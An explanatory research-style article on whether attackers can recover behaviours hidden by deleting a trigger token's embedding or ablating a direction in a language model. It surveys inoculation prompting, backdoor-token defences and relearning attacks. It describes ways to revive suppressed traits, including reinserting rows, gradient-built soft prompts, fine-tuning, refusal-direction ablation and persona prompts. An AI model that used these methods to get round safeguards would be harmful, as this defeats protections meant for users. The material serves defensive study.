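# Can a deleted trigger embedding or an ablated direction be rediscovered by attackers?

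## What is deleted, and what would count as finding it again?

Deleting a trigger embedding and ablating a direction are two ways for a developer to disable a behaviour in a language model without retraining the model from scratch. Deleting a trigger embedding removes an input that switches the behaviour on. Ablating a direction removes a part of the model's internal activity that the behaviour depends on. Both operations are attractive because they take little compute and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged. But because they change so little, they may not last. If the mechanism that produces the behaviour is still in the model, someone may find another way to activate it.

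Suppose a model gives sensible advice about extreme sports unless the conversation starts with a special token, ⟨z⟩. With ⟨z⟩ present, the model tells beginners to skip lessons and safety gear. The developer deletes ⟨z⟩ before release. Does this remove the reckless behavior, or only the means of triggering it?

The example is close to a real one. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on reckless sports advice so that the recklessness became tied to a new token, then served the models without that token. The training data also included historical background about the sports that was worth learning, and the token was there to absorb the recklessness. A control token is a special token that training has tied to a behaviour. A trigger is any input, whether a token, a phrase or a bare vector, that switches on an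 otherwise absent behaviour.

### From text to internal activity

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. In an example from Rose-Hulman lecture slides (2024), "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model uses each number to look up one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, and it is all that the model receives of the token. In models of the size that Africa and Holmes used, a row holds roughly 5,000 numbers.

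The vectors then pass up through a stack of blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual height of the stack at 12 to 96 blocks or more. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer, which works on each position separately. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at a given token position is the residual stream, and after *n* layers it is

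h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

where e is the embedding row (plus, in some models, a vector for the token's position) and each o is what one layer added. At the top of the stack a second table, the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token from those scores. The second table also has a row for each token. A complete deletion of ⟨z⟩ therefore takes out two rows, or one in models that use the same table at both ends.

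The additive picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper analysed toy models of at most two layers, but the sum is a property of the architecture and holds at any size. The paper also noted that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it, so what ⟨z⟩ contributes at the bottom can still be present many layers up. Each later layer responds to the total, whatever produced it. If some other input could produce the same total, the later layers would behave exactly as if ⟨z⟩ had been there.

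A direction is a vector of length one in the model's residual stream space. According to a fairly well supported hypothesis, models represent many concepts as directions. In notes on neural mechanics from Northeastern, the strength of a concept is the dot product a · d, where a is the model's activity and d is the concept's direction. This number is large when the activity points along d and zero when it has no component in that direction. Africa and Holmes worked with a direction for recklessness. They measured how far each fine-tuned model had shifted along it when no system prompt was present, and compared the shift with how much reckless advice the model gave unprompted. The two rose together, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.94 across six combinations of model and topic. That is decent evidence that the direction is related to recklessness, but it doesn't rule out that the model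 also represents recklessness elsewhere.

One more piece of equipment is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Doing this to every weight is expensive, so a LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the inner dimension they share is the rank. For a square matrix 5,000 wide, a correction of rank 32 needs 320,000 numbers, while the full matrix has 25 million. Africa and Holmes trained adapters of rank 32 on the reckless examples. In the running example, the adapter therefore contains the recklessness, and the developer ships it with the model, withholding only the rows for ⟨z⟩.

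### An input gone, or a component of activity gone

Deleting an embedding row removes one possible input and leaves every other weight unchanged. A prompt without ⟨z⟩ never used that row, so the deletion should barely affect ordinary conversations. When Africa and Holmes compared models with and without the row on prompts that did not use it, the share of misaligned answers differed by at most one percentage point. The deletion protects only by preventing users from entering the ⟨z⟩ token. If someone types the characters that spell ⟨z⟩, the tokenizer splits them into ordinary pieces and the model receives the rows for those.

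In directional ablation, the developer subtracts from the model's internal activity whatever part of it lies along the chosen direction, either while the model runs or permanently, by editing the weights that write to the stream. Suppose the developer of the sports model had done this with the recklessness direction and left ⟨z⟩ in the vocabulary. The model would still look up the token's row, but the ablation would remove any push along that direction before later layers could use it. The same would be true of triggers the developer had never thought of, which is an advantage over deleting a row. The drawback is that ablation also removes harmless uses of the direction, such as helping the model understand recklessness well enough to warn against it. If the behaviour also depends on other directions, ablating this one may not stop it.

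Attackers can use the same operation. The best-known target is the refusal direction. If someone who has the weights removes it, a model trained to decline harmful requests stops declining them.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods of unlearning (making a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities) by their aim. Removal-intended methods try to get rid of the internal knowledge, while suppression-intended methods accept that it may still be there and restrict the output. The paper measures both against an ideal, a model retrained without the unwanted data. By that standard, deleting the trigger's embedding row is suppression, because a model that had never seen the reckless examples would have no adapter trained on them. Ren and colleagues also report growing evidence that many methods designed for removal behave like suppression in practice. They note that a duty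 to erase personal data may demand removal, while a developer who wants to keep harmful content out of a model's answers may need only control over the output.

### Four ways for a behaviour to return

The simplest form of rediscovery is *reinsertion*, in which someone puts the original vector back. Africa and Holmes did this to their own models as a test. With the row restored and ⟨z⟩ in the prompt, a judge model scored the advice 0.52 to 0.55 higher for danger than the base model's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The token also raised the log-odds of a reckless answer over a safe answer to the same question by 32 to 72 nats, where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The recklessness had therefore remained in the model while the row was missing. A developer may want this, for instance to keep a dual-use skill available to trusted users, but it makes the vector a secret worth guarding.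 The two rows take up only about 20 kilobytes.

*Rediscovery* means getting the behaviour back without the original vector, by finding an input or a vector that has the same effect on later layers, even if it doesn't resemble the original. For the sports model, that would be a phrase or a vector that puts the residual stream into much the same state as ⟨z⟩ did.

A behaviour can also come back by *another route*, one that never passes through the deleted part. The simplest is a direct request. A model fine-tuned on reckless advice has learned to write it, so a blunt enough request for bad advice may get some, even though the request leaves the model in a quite different state from the one ⟨z⟩ produced. Africa and Holmes found this when they used a computer search to look for prompts that would revive the trait. The search succeeded on two of their three models, but the prompts it found were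 garbled but explicit requests for wrong advice, and they did not put the model in the region of internal states that belonged to the token. The difference doesn't matter to someone who follows the advice, but it matters to the developer, because blocking everything that resembles ⟨z⟩ would not block this kind of route. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the model's answers alone and has to look at its internal activity.

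Finally, an attacker can *teach the behaviour anew*. Given enough examples of reckless advice, any capable model will learn to produce it, even one that never had the trait. If an attack on the sports model does only this, its success doesn't show whether the deletion held. Teaching a behaviour can be hard to distinguish from recovering it, even when the attack leaves the weights unchanged. An attacker who tunes an input until the model gives one particular answer may have put that answer into the input. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this by requiring every attack to be universal, meaning optimised to work on any question rather than a single one. If an attack also works on questions it was not optimised on, it has more likely drawn out something the model already had.

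### What the attacker can do

Which of these returns is feasible depends on the attacker's access. Five levels cover the evidence.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing text | Enter anything a keyboard can produce | Any user of a chat service or an API |
| Typing text found with gradients | Enter text that an optimiser constructed on the weights of this model or a similar one | A user who also has a suitable model to compute on |
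| Supplying arbitrary input vectors | Feed in vectors that match no token, with the weights unchanged | Anyone running a downloaded or stolen model |
| Changing the weights | Fine-tune the model or edit its matrices | The same people, and customers of a fine-tuning service |
| Changing the weights with removed data in hand | Fine-tune on a sample of what the developer wanted gone | The same people, if they can get the sample |

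A gradient measures how a small change in each input number would alter the output, so an attacker can use it to guide a search instead of guessing. This is awkward with typed text, because the input must consist of tokens that ordinary text can produce. Che and colleagues note that the possible strings of 20 tokens far outnumber the particles in the known universe, but each string is a combination of fixed rows from the embedding table, and the attacker cannot stop halfway between two rows. An attacker who can supply arbitrary vectors can adjust each number gradually until the output changes as desired. The resulting input is called a soft prompt, and it need not correspond to anything a person could write.

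For the sports model, the "removed data" at the last level would be some of the reckless answers used in training. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes an attacker of this type, who has the unlearned weights, a small part of the data to be forgotten, and the computing power of a single graphics card, but no earlier version of the model. In this attack, called a relearning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model to recover the rest of the forgotten data.

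That exclusion is important for deleted rows. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) says that most unlearning papers never state what attacker they assume. It proposes that researchers specify the permitted queries, the access to weights, the information an API returns, and whether the attacker can still get versions from before the unlearning. An attacker with an old copy can compare it with the new one. If the developer of the sports model ever released a version with ⟨z⟩ in its vocabulary, everyone who kept that version already has the original vector and does not need to rediscover it.

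The levels are also not strictly ordered. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change the weights without seeing them, and usually cannot supply their own vector.

### Why the same deletion can hold in one place and fail in another

Behind an API, the company runs the tokenizer, the embedding table and everything above it, while users send text. Since no text maps to ⟨z⟩ any longer, users can't reach the deleted row. Some ordinary text might still have the same effect as the row or get around the need for it. Whether such text exists is an open question in each case, and the answer may be yes. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), suppressing a behaviour is enough against casual attempts at extraction but not against a determined adversary who searches systematically.

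If the same weights are published, an attacker can bypass the tokenizer. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) note in *Soft Prompt Threats* that attack research concentrated on text because services such as ChatGPT accept only text, whereas anyone with an open model can work on the vectors directly. Such an attacker can easily add a row to the embedding table. The only difficulty is finding the right 5,000 numbers to put in it, and the attacker can search for them using gradients from the model, whose adapter is still trained to respond to the trigger. If that fails, the attacker can fine-tune the model. Africa and Holmes tested only attacks through prompts, and they expect that stronger attacks with access to the weights would likely work.

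The deletion is the same in both settings, but the sports model behind the API was protected by the company's control over access. Releasing the weights gives up that control permanently, because the developer cannot patch copies on other people's machines. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Testing a model only through typed prompts can therefore support a claim about an API, but offers very little support for one about a download. Developers have not always acted on this. Che and colleagues observe that, by Meta's own published accounts, its testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their open release did not include attacks that tamper with the model's internals. The cyber-defence survey finds the same gap in research on unlearning, where most evaluations assume an attacker who can only send queries. But Thaker and colleagues argue that restricting access to the weights is probably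 more realistic than limiting what people ask.

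## How is a behaviour tied to a token that is later deleted?

Deleting a token disables a behaviour only if training has first made the behaviour depend on that token. The technique for creating such a dependence is older than the idea of deleting anything. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model of 1.63 billion parameters on texts that began with a control code, usually the name of the source the text came from. An ordinary language model learns how probable each token is given the tokens before it. CTRL learned how probable each token is given the earlier tokens and the code c:

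p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The training loss was the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all the texts. Since c appears in every factor, it can influence every word. Given the opening "A knife" and the code for horror, the model wrote about a knife handle coming through a hole. With the code for reviews, it wrote that the knife did its job well and rated it 4.0. Users typed the codes themselves, because the model was designed to let them control its output.

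*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used the same device for safety. A classifier scored each sentence of the training text, for example for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" tag before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, which a filter would have removed, but it learned them as text that follows a bad tag. Text it generated after a good tag had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports a step close to deletion. In the toxicity experiments, the researchers set the probability of both tags to zero during generation, so the model could not write a bad tag and then continue from it. A model that can generate its own trigger can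 activate the behaviour tied to it, which is a reason to remove a token's unembedding row along with its embedding row.

### Why a plain-English label leaves a trigger

Inoculation prompting replaces the special tag with an ordinary sentence. A developer who has to fine-tune on flawed examples adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that asks for the flaw. If the examples contain reckless sports advice, the prompt would tell the model that it gives dangerous advice. After training, the developer leaves the sentence out, and the model mostly doesn't show the flaw. The technique is useful because a model fine-tuned only on reckless sports advice may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

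Two explanations of why this works have different implications for a token. Under the first, the sentence already makes the flawed answers likely, so the examples teach the model little and its default behaviour hardly changes. The label would then have to mean something to the model before fine-tuning starts. Under the second, the model learns to associate what it is taught with any fixed text that accompanies the training examples, so a meaningless label should work. There is evidence for both. Early experiments found meaningless prompts rather ineffective, but Riché and Warncke later reproduced a substantial share of the effect with irrelevant patterns, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) recounts.

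On either account, the flaw is still in the weights, and an English sentence can trigger it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports this in models it fine-tuned on insecure code under a label that described the assistant as malicious and evil. With an ordinary system prompt, the models very rarely showed broad misalignment. A short prompt expressing the same idea as the label easily brought it back. Prompts that only mentioned writing code also brought it back to some degree, including one that asked for secure code.

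The developer can't withdraw such a label, because it consists of words the model needs for everything else. Africa and Holmes inoculated sports models with the English label, then prompted them with that label or a close variant. Between 14% and 44% of the answers to unrelated open questions were misaligned, depending on the model. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, so the weakness is relevant to production systems.

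### Training a token in order to remove it

The sports model with its token ⟨z⟩ is an example of neologism inoculation prompting (NIP), which Africa and Holmes developed to get rid of the typeable label. They built on neologism learning, in which a developer adds a new word to a finished model by training only the word's vector. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a word that makes a model answer incorrectly. Its vector started as a copy of the vector for "single". When the researchers asked the model what kind of answers the new word described, its replies indicated that they were wrong. A trained vector can therefore acquire a meaning that the model can describe.

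NIP starts with about a thousand requests, each paired with a reckless answer and a sensible one, so that the two answers differ mainly in recklessness and not in topic. The developer then adds a row e_z to the model's input table and a row u_z to its output table. Both begin as copies of the rows for "thing". Using an unrelated word matters because, when the rows started from "dangerous" instead, English requests for bad advice elicited more of the trait afterwards.

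Next the developer trains these two rows and nothing else. The training questions use the pairs in several ways. Some show the model an answer and ask whether it contains ⟨z⟩, or show two answers and ask which contains more. Others ask the model to name the behaviour it has just seen, and for a reckless answer the correct reply is ⟨z⟩ itself. That is why the token needs an output row. The loss is

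L(e_z, u_z) = −E[log p(a | q)] + λ · Σ max(0, ‖v‖ − m)²

Here q is a question, a is the correct reply, and E is the average over all the questions. The sum runs over the two new rows v, ‖v‖ is the length of a row, m is the median length of the rows already in the input table, and λ is 0.1. The first term falls as the model gives the correct replies more probability. A new row adds nothing to the second term if its length is at most m, and otherwise adds λ times the square of the excess. If m were 1 and e_z had length 1.5, the penalty for that row would be 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. Up to this point the model's own weights are unchanged, so it is no more reckless than before.

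The recklessness comes in with the next step. The developer freezes the two rows and trains a LoRA adapter φ on 5,000 examples. In half of them the system prompt consists of ⟨z⟩ alone, and the answer is reckless but includes some history of the sport. In the other half, the clean examples, the system prompt is neutral, unrelated or a denial of the trait, and the answer is sensible and also includes history. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

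L(φ) = −Σ log p(y | s, x)

where s is the system prompt, x the request and y the answer. The probability comes from the original weights θ with the adapter φ added, and the sum covers both halves. In words, the adapter should make every answer as probable as possible given its request and its system prompt. Nothing in the formula singles out recklessness. The arrangement of the data does this, because ⟨z⟩ predicts which answers are reckless, while the history appears with and without it. Finally, the developer ships θ and φ without the two rows.

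The token hardly evokes recklessness before the adapter is trained. On the untouched Qwen model, ⟨z⟩ raised the log-odds of a reckless answer over a sensible one by 0.6 to 1.6 nats, and on Gemma it had no effect. The English label raised them by 4 to 14 nats. When Africa and Holmes asked the models for a synonym of ⟨z⟩, Qwen's replies included "risky" and "careless", but Gemma's included "understand" and "succeed", and OLMo's included "entity" and "object". NIP still lowered recklessness on all three models. This favours the view that fine-tuning ties a trait to whatever text accompanies it.

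Training the token still helps. Average leakage (the trait's strength under prompts that don't ask for it) was 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trained token, and 0.152 with an untrained copy of "thing" that went through every other step. The evidence for this difference is moderate, since results from repeated runs of the two methods overlapped in three of the six comparisons. The untrained token was also much easier to bypass with typed text.

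### What appears with the token gone

Deleting a token can withhold only the part of a trait that training has tied to it. Africa and Holmes measured how much of the trait remained under five kinds of system prompt that did not ask for it, and with no system prompt. On sports, models fine-tuned without any inoculation had danger scores of 0.89 (Qwen), 0.77 (Gemma) and 0.43 (OLMo). NIP reduced these to 0.12, 0.12 and 0.22, but an English label combined with clean examples did nearly as well, at 0.14, 0.12 and 0.24. The special token therefore offers almost no extra protection in ordinary use, though it has the advantage that users can't type it.

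Some of the useful behaviour can disappear along with the token. After deletion, 98.5% of Qwen's sports answers and 89% of Gemma's still contained history, but only 49% of OLMo's did. On medical questions, OLMo's figure fell to 15%, compared with 55% under the English label. The words that ⟨z⟩ made more likely inside the fine-tuned OLMo model included "originated" and "Began", which are natural openings for a historical remark, so part of the history had evidently become attached to ⟨z⟩ as well. With more clean examples, OLMo's retention on sports rose to the level of the English label. On finance it rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 47% under the English label.

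NIP failed on the sycophancy test, which measured how often the model agreed with users' wrong answers after fine-tuning on examples of an assistant agreeing with answers users had proposed.

| Share of wrong answers affirmed, no label present | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 29.8% | 14.9% |
| English label with clean examples | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| NIP, token deleted | 27.4% | 18.1% |

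The token had almost no effect on Qwen, and OLMo was slightly more sycophantic with it than with no inoculation. The models had learned to agree by default, independently of ⟨z⟩, so deleting ⟨z⟩ did not stop them. Bad training doesn't explain this, because the token scored 90% on held-out questions about its pairs, and a second token, trained on pairs closer to the fine-tuning data, leaked about as much.

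NIP also failed to prevent harassment. After fine-tuning on toxic replies to posts on Reddit's Change My View forum, NIP models scored about 0.20 for harassment with no label present, compared with 0.25 on Qwen, 0.23 on Gemma and only 0.09 on OLMo without inoculation. The English label left about as much harassment, so this is a weakness of inoculation more than of the token. Deleting a whole set of parameters that had absorbed the harmful examples lowered the score to about 0.04 on Qwen and OLMo. The training pairs may partly explain NIP's result. Each paired a toxic reply with a machine-written civil version, so the two differed in style as well as toxicity, and the resulting tokens were poor labels for the behaviour.

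Even where NIP works, how well it works can depend on luck. In one coding experiment, the unwanted trait was hard-coding the answer to a visible test instead of solving the problem. The researchers trained four tokens in the same way on Qwen, and the share of solutions that were still hard-coded ranged from 4% to 14% depending on the token. They found no reliable way to pick a good token in advance.

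### Marking hazardous knowledge in the training text

Lee and colleagues use a token to withhold knowledge, whereas NIP withholds a manner of answering. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts with continued pretraining, in which a finished model is trained on more raw text. This text included 5,000 documents from a biology corpus associated with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark for hazardous knowledge. The researchers scored each sentence on whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine, and put the token before the 40.5% of sentences that scored above a threshold. They excluded the token's own positions from the loss.

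Fine-tuning then attached a behaviour to the token. The training data contained 2,000 hazardous questions with the token directly before the correct answer, 500 of the same questions with no token and a refusal, and about 7,000 harmless examples. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9% when the token was absent. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because a refusal counts as no answer. Average accuracy on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training lowered hazardous accuracy further, to 1.9%, but it also reduced the ordinary score to 47.9%. Both stages of Token Inoculation contributed, since hazardous accuracy fell only to 36.9% without the marks in the pretraining text.

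The model still had all of the knowledge. In a test simulating deployment, the provider's software inserted the token, and the model answered with 80.4% accuracy and no refusals. Lee and colleagues consider this retained knowledge a strength. When they varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, the models that knew more of the hazardous material were also better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing closely related harmless ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). If it holds generally, models that refuse more precisely also tend to contain more hazardous knowledge for an attacker to recover.

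### Teaching the token's meaning before fine-tuning

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give a token a much richer meaning. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in a special quarantine mode and behave well outside it, and used a single new token as the mode's name. The researchers then trained the model to hold conversations before fine-tuning it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts placing it in quarantine mode.

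Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the risky-advice data, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. On a set of broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model kept harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the risky-advice questions and about as well on the broader tests, with much less effort. Midtraining did better in one reinforcement learning experiment where, unlike inoculation prompting, it prevented the misalignment from spreading in every run.

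The results also depended heavily on the training recipe. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the model worse, and the recipe did not transfer well to models of 30 or 550 billion parameters. Some of the benefit had little to do with what the documents taught about safety, since documents with harmless content, including some in which the special mode made an AI relate everything to baking, still lowered misalignment by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. Mentioning quarantine in ordinary words was enough to bring much of the misalignment back.

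Africa and Holmes suggest that midtraining fell short because it did not include fine-tuning under the trained token. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment, since the system prompts in the risky-advice stage did contain the token. Two other differences from NIP seem more likely to matter. O'Brien and colleagues embedded the token in English sentences, and their risky-advice stage had no clean examples to show the model how to behave without it. When Africa and Holmes placed their own token beside an English description of the trait, the model tied the trait to the English. But a neutral English frame did little harm on Qwen, so the missing clean examples may matter more.

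### Who is supposed to be unable to use the token

These methods withhold the token in different ways, and only NIP deletes its rows. Another design adds no new token. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer helpfully, answer without restraint or refuse, depending on which of three random strings appeared in the system prompt. The provider adds the string on its own server, where users don't see it. The unrestrained mode is meant for internal safety testing.

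| Method | What the developer withholds | Attacker it is meant to stop | Outside its protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIP | The token's two rows | A user who can send any text but does not control how the model runs | Anyone with the weights, who could reinsert the rows or undo the fine-tuning |
| Token Inoculation | The token, which only the provider's software can place before an answer | An API user who sees the output and its token scores | Anyone with the weights |
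| Inoculation Midtraining | The token, in system prompts and if necessary in the model's own output | None in particular; the main tests used ordinary prompts | Determined attackers, and bad data in a training stage the developer did not suspect |
| Secret strings | Knowledge of the string | An API user who does not know it | Anyone who learns the string |

The secret strings are made of ordinary characters, so only secrecy protects them, as with a password. If one leaks, any user can type it, and the developer can't remove it from the vocabulary without also removing pieces of ordinary words. A leaked ⟨z⟩ vector would be useless to someone who can only send text.

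### Neutralising a trigger that someone else planted

A developer may also want to disable a trigger without knowing what it is. In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned examples to the training data so that a certain word or style makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) defends against an attacker who can poison the data but does not control the training. The defence relies on a backdoor being easier to learn than the real task. When training can change only the embedding table, the rows for trigger words move further than those for other words. In one attack, this gap was about ten times as large as when training could change the whole model.

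The defence searches for suspicious rows in three rounds. In the opening round, the defender trains only the embedding table on the possibly poisoned data, ranks all tokens by how far their rows have moved, and flags a small share at the top. The next round repeats this with a stripped-down model that has only an embedding table and a final classifier. The last one repeats it again after removing the tokens just flagged from the data, so that subtler triggers can show up. The defender then repairs every flagged row number by number. With ε the row before training, ε′ the row afterwards, d̄ the average movement of a row and p the padding token (a filler without content), the repaired value at position i of token t is

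- ε′ᵢ(t), if |ε′ᵢ(t) − εᵢ(t)| < d̄
- ε′ᵢ(p), otherwise

Numbers that barely changed are therefore kept, while those that changed a lot are replaced with the filler's. This preserves more of a word's ordinary meaning than replacing the whole row. Brief fine-tuning on clean data repairs some of the remaining damage.

On a film-review task with BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the defence cut the success rate of a rare trigger word from 100% to 6.0%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 91.1% to 90.4%. It cut the success rate of a trigger sentence from 100% to 5.5%. Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to defend against, since they have no fixed words, and still worked 24% of the time on this task and 37% of the time on a news task. The defence was also effective when the attacker had poisoned only 0.7% of the data, where six other defences did much worse.

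In one variant, Jiang and colleagues replaced the flagged rows with the same words' rows from the original public model, which had not been poisoned. The trigger sentence still worked 99.9% of the time. The other layers had evidently learned to respond to the words' ordinary vectors, so the backdoor did not need the changes to the rows. Overwriting the rows with filler stopped the backdoor because those layers no longer received the vectors they responded to. The layers probably kept the learned response, as they do in the sports model when ⟨z⟩ is deleted.

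Jiang and colleagues say they can't guarantee protection against more advanced attacks and have no theory of why the defence works. After the defence, a trigger sentence worked 5% of the time on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but every test was a classification task with a few possible labels. They leave open whether the method would work on more advanced language models.

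## Can typed text bring the behaviour back?

Deleting the rows for ⟨z⟩ stops API users from triggering the sports model's recklessness only if no other text has the same effect as the token. Africa and Holmes searched for such text, by hand and by computer, on their three models. They fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds, and most of the figures below are averages over the three runs.

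### Asking for the trait in plain English

An attacker would most obviously try typing a description of the trait. To see what deleting the token adds, we need to compare against a model with similar training but an English label instead of the token. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced a suitable method, stratified inoculation prompting, which the previous section described as using an English label with clean examples.

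Africa and Holmes typed the English label, two paraphrases of it and two versions with one word changed, and then asked eight open questions unrelated to sport. On Qwen, 32.1% of the answers were misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with 0.1% after NIP. The rates were 19.5% and 5.6% on Gemma, and 12.2% and 1.0% on OLMo. Models trained on reckless financial advice gave similar results.

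The gap was smaller on medical advice, at 22.4% against 6.5% on Qwen and 14.9% against 7.6% on Gemma. On a fourth task, where the trait was unpopular taste in art and music, NIP made almost no difference on those two models. But deleting a token could hide little on this task, because the untouched Qwen and Gemma models already gave misaligned answers 19.2% and 17.0% of the time when asked for unpopular tastes, more often than any of the fine-tuned models.

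A second test combined questions from the training domain with 21 typed prompts. The prompts included the English label, its translations, descriptions of a reckless adviser, malicious personas, and look-alikes of the token such as the bare letter z. A judge model rated how dangerous the advice was from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the base model's score under the same prompt, since most models will give some bad advice if told to. The table shows the most effective of the 21 prompts for each model. The first number is for an English label trained on the same examples as NIP, and the second is for NIP.

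| Highest score above the base model (English label / NIP) | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.46 / −0.03 | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.51 / −0.03 |
| Finance | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.21 / −0.05 | 0.17 / 0.01 |
| Medical | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.13 |
| Unpopular taste | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.07 |

On sports and finance, nothing on the list made the NIP models noticeably more dangerous than models that had never seen the reckless examples. Their advice could still be dangerous, because even the base Qwen model scored 0.79 for danger when asked for a careless answer. On medical advice, however, typed prompts recovered part of the trait, and on the coding task from the previous section, typed descriptions of hard-coding brought hard-coding back in Qwen and Gemma.

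The list leaves out three role-play prompts, which asked for bad advice as fiction or as material for a safety video. On OLMo's sports and medical tasks, these prompts raised danger by 0.12 to 0.30 in every fine-tuned model, with or without inoculation.

The danger score can also hide real recovery in the fine-tuned model, because it subtracts the base model's score, and a base model told to be malicious may write something absurd that scores high for danger though nobody would follow it. Africa and Holmes noticed this late and rescored the sports and finance answers, counting only those that were both dangerous and believable as sincere advice. Qwen and OLMo still looked good, with the worst prompt outside role-play adding at most 0.04 to the share of such answers. On Gemma sports, however, a persona of a coach who scorns safety rules added 0.37. The corresponding figures for the English-label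 models were 0.35 to 0.84. A second judge model agreed with 85% of the believability ratings, and its disagreements suggest that the first judge was, if anything, too harsh on NIP. Even so, the coach persona, a single hand-written sentence, recovered a good part of the trait on Gemma, and the original score had missed it.

### An untypeable token can have a typeable double

Using a trigger token that users can't type doesn't protect a model if an ordinary word produces the same effect. This happened in two control experiments. One used the untrained copy of "thing" from the previous section. On Qwen's sports model, typing "thing" after the deletion raised danger by 0.47 above the base model, compared with 0.52 for putting the deleted token back. The developer had removed one copy of the vector, but another remained in the vocabulary as the embedding of "thing". Gemma behaved in the same way.

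The other control gave the token a random vector of typical length that matched no word. On Qwen, typing the single letter z still raised danger by 0.27. The letter had no special connection with the vector, but both made the system prompt one token long, and the model had apparently learned to be reckless whenever the prompt had that form. The random vector did better on Gemma, where it came close to the trained token. On OLMo, however, the model with the random vector leaked the trait without any trigger about as much as it did with the copy of "thing".

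The researchers also typed 500 random tokens, one at a time, to measure how much of each label's effect on the model's internal activity they could reproduce. A typical token reproduced 77 to 100% of the shift caused by the copy of "thing", 45 to 98% of the shift caused by the random vector, and 12 to 40% of the shift caused by the trained token. Training the token on pairs of reckless and sensible answers therefore seems to make the model respond to something more specific than the mere presence of a short system prompt.

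The same training backfires on a label that users can type. Africa and Holmes used the same pairs to train a small adapter to strengthen the English label's meaning, but the label became a stronger trigger in five of six combinations of model and task. For OLMo on the finance task, the rate of misaligned answers under the typed label rose from 1.5% to 18.4%.

### How far typed prompts are from the token's state

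These results suggest a geometric explanation. ⟨z⟩ may put the model into an internal state that no typed prompt comes near, in which case nobody could produce its effect by typing. To test this on the sports models, Africa and Holmes recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, averaged over the middle layers. They recorded it with no system prompt, with ⟨z⟩, and with about 1,040 typed system prompts. Around 1,000 of these were random single tokens, and the rest included the recovery prompts and the models' own synonyms for ⟨z⟩.

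They compared the states in two ways. Let h_z be the state under the token, h₀ the state with no system prompt, and hᵢ the state under typed prompt i. The first measure, isolation, is the distance from the token's state to its nearest typed neighbour, relative to the usual gap between neighbours:

isolation = minᵢ ‖h_z − hᵢ‖ / medianⱼ (minᵢ≠ⱼ ‖hⱼ − hᵢ‖)

A value of 1 means that the token is about as close to a typed prompt as typed prompts are to each other. The second measure, extent, asks how far typed prompts go in the token's direction. Let p be h_z − h₀ with its components along the two main directions of variation among the typed states removed. Then

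extent = maxᵢ ((hᵢ − h₀) · p) / ((h_z − h₀) · p)

An extent of 100% means that some typed prompt pushes the model as far along p as the token does.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any point looks separate from the others when measured along its own direction. The researchers therefore repeated both measurements with each typed prompt in place of the token, and used the results as a baseline.

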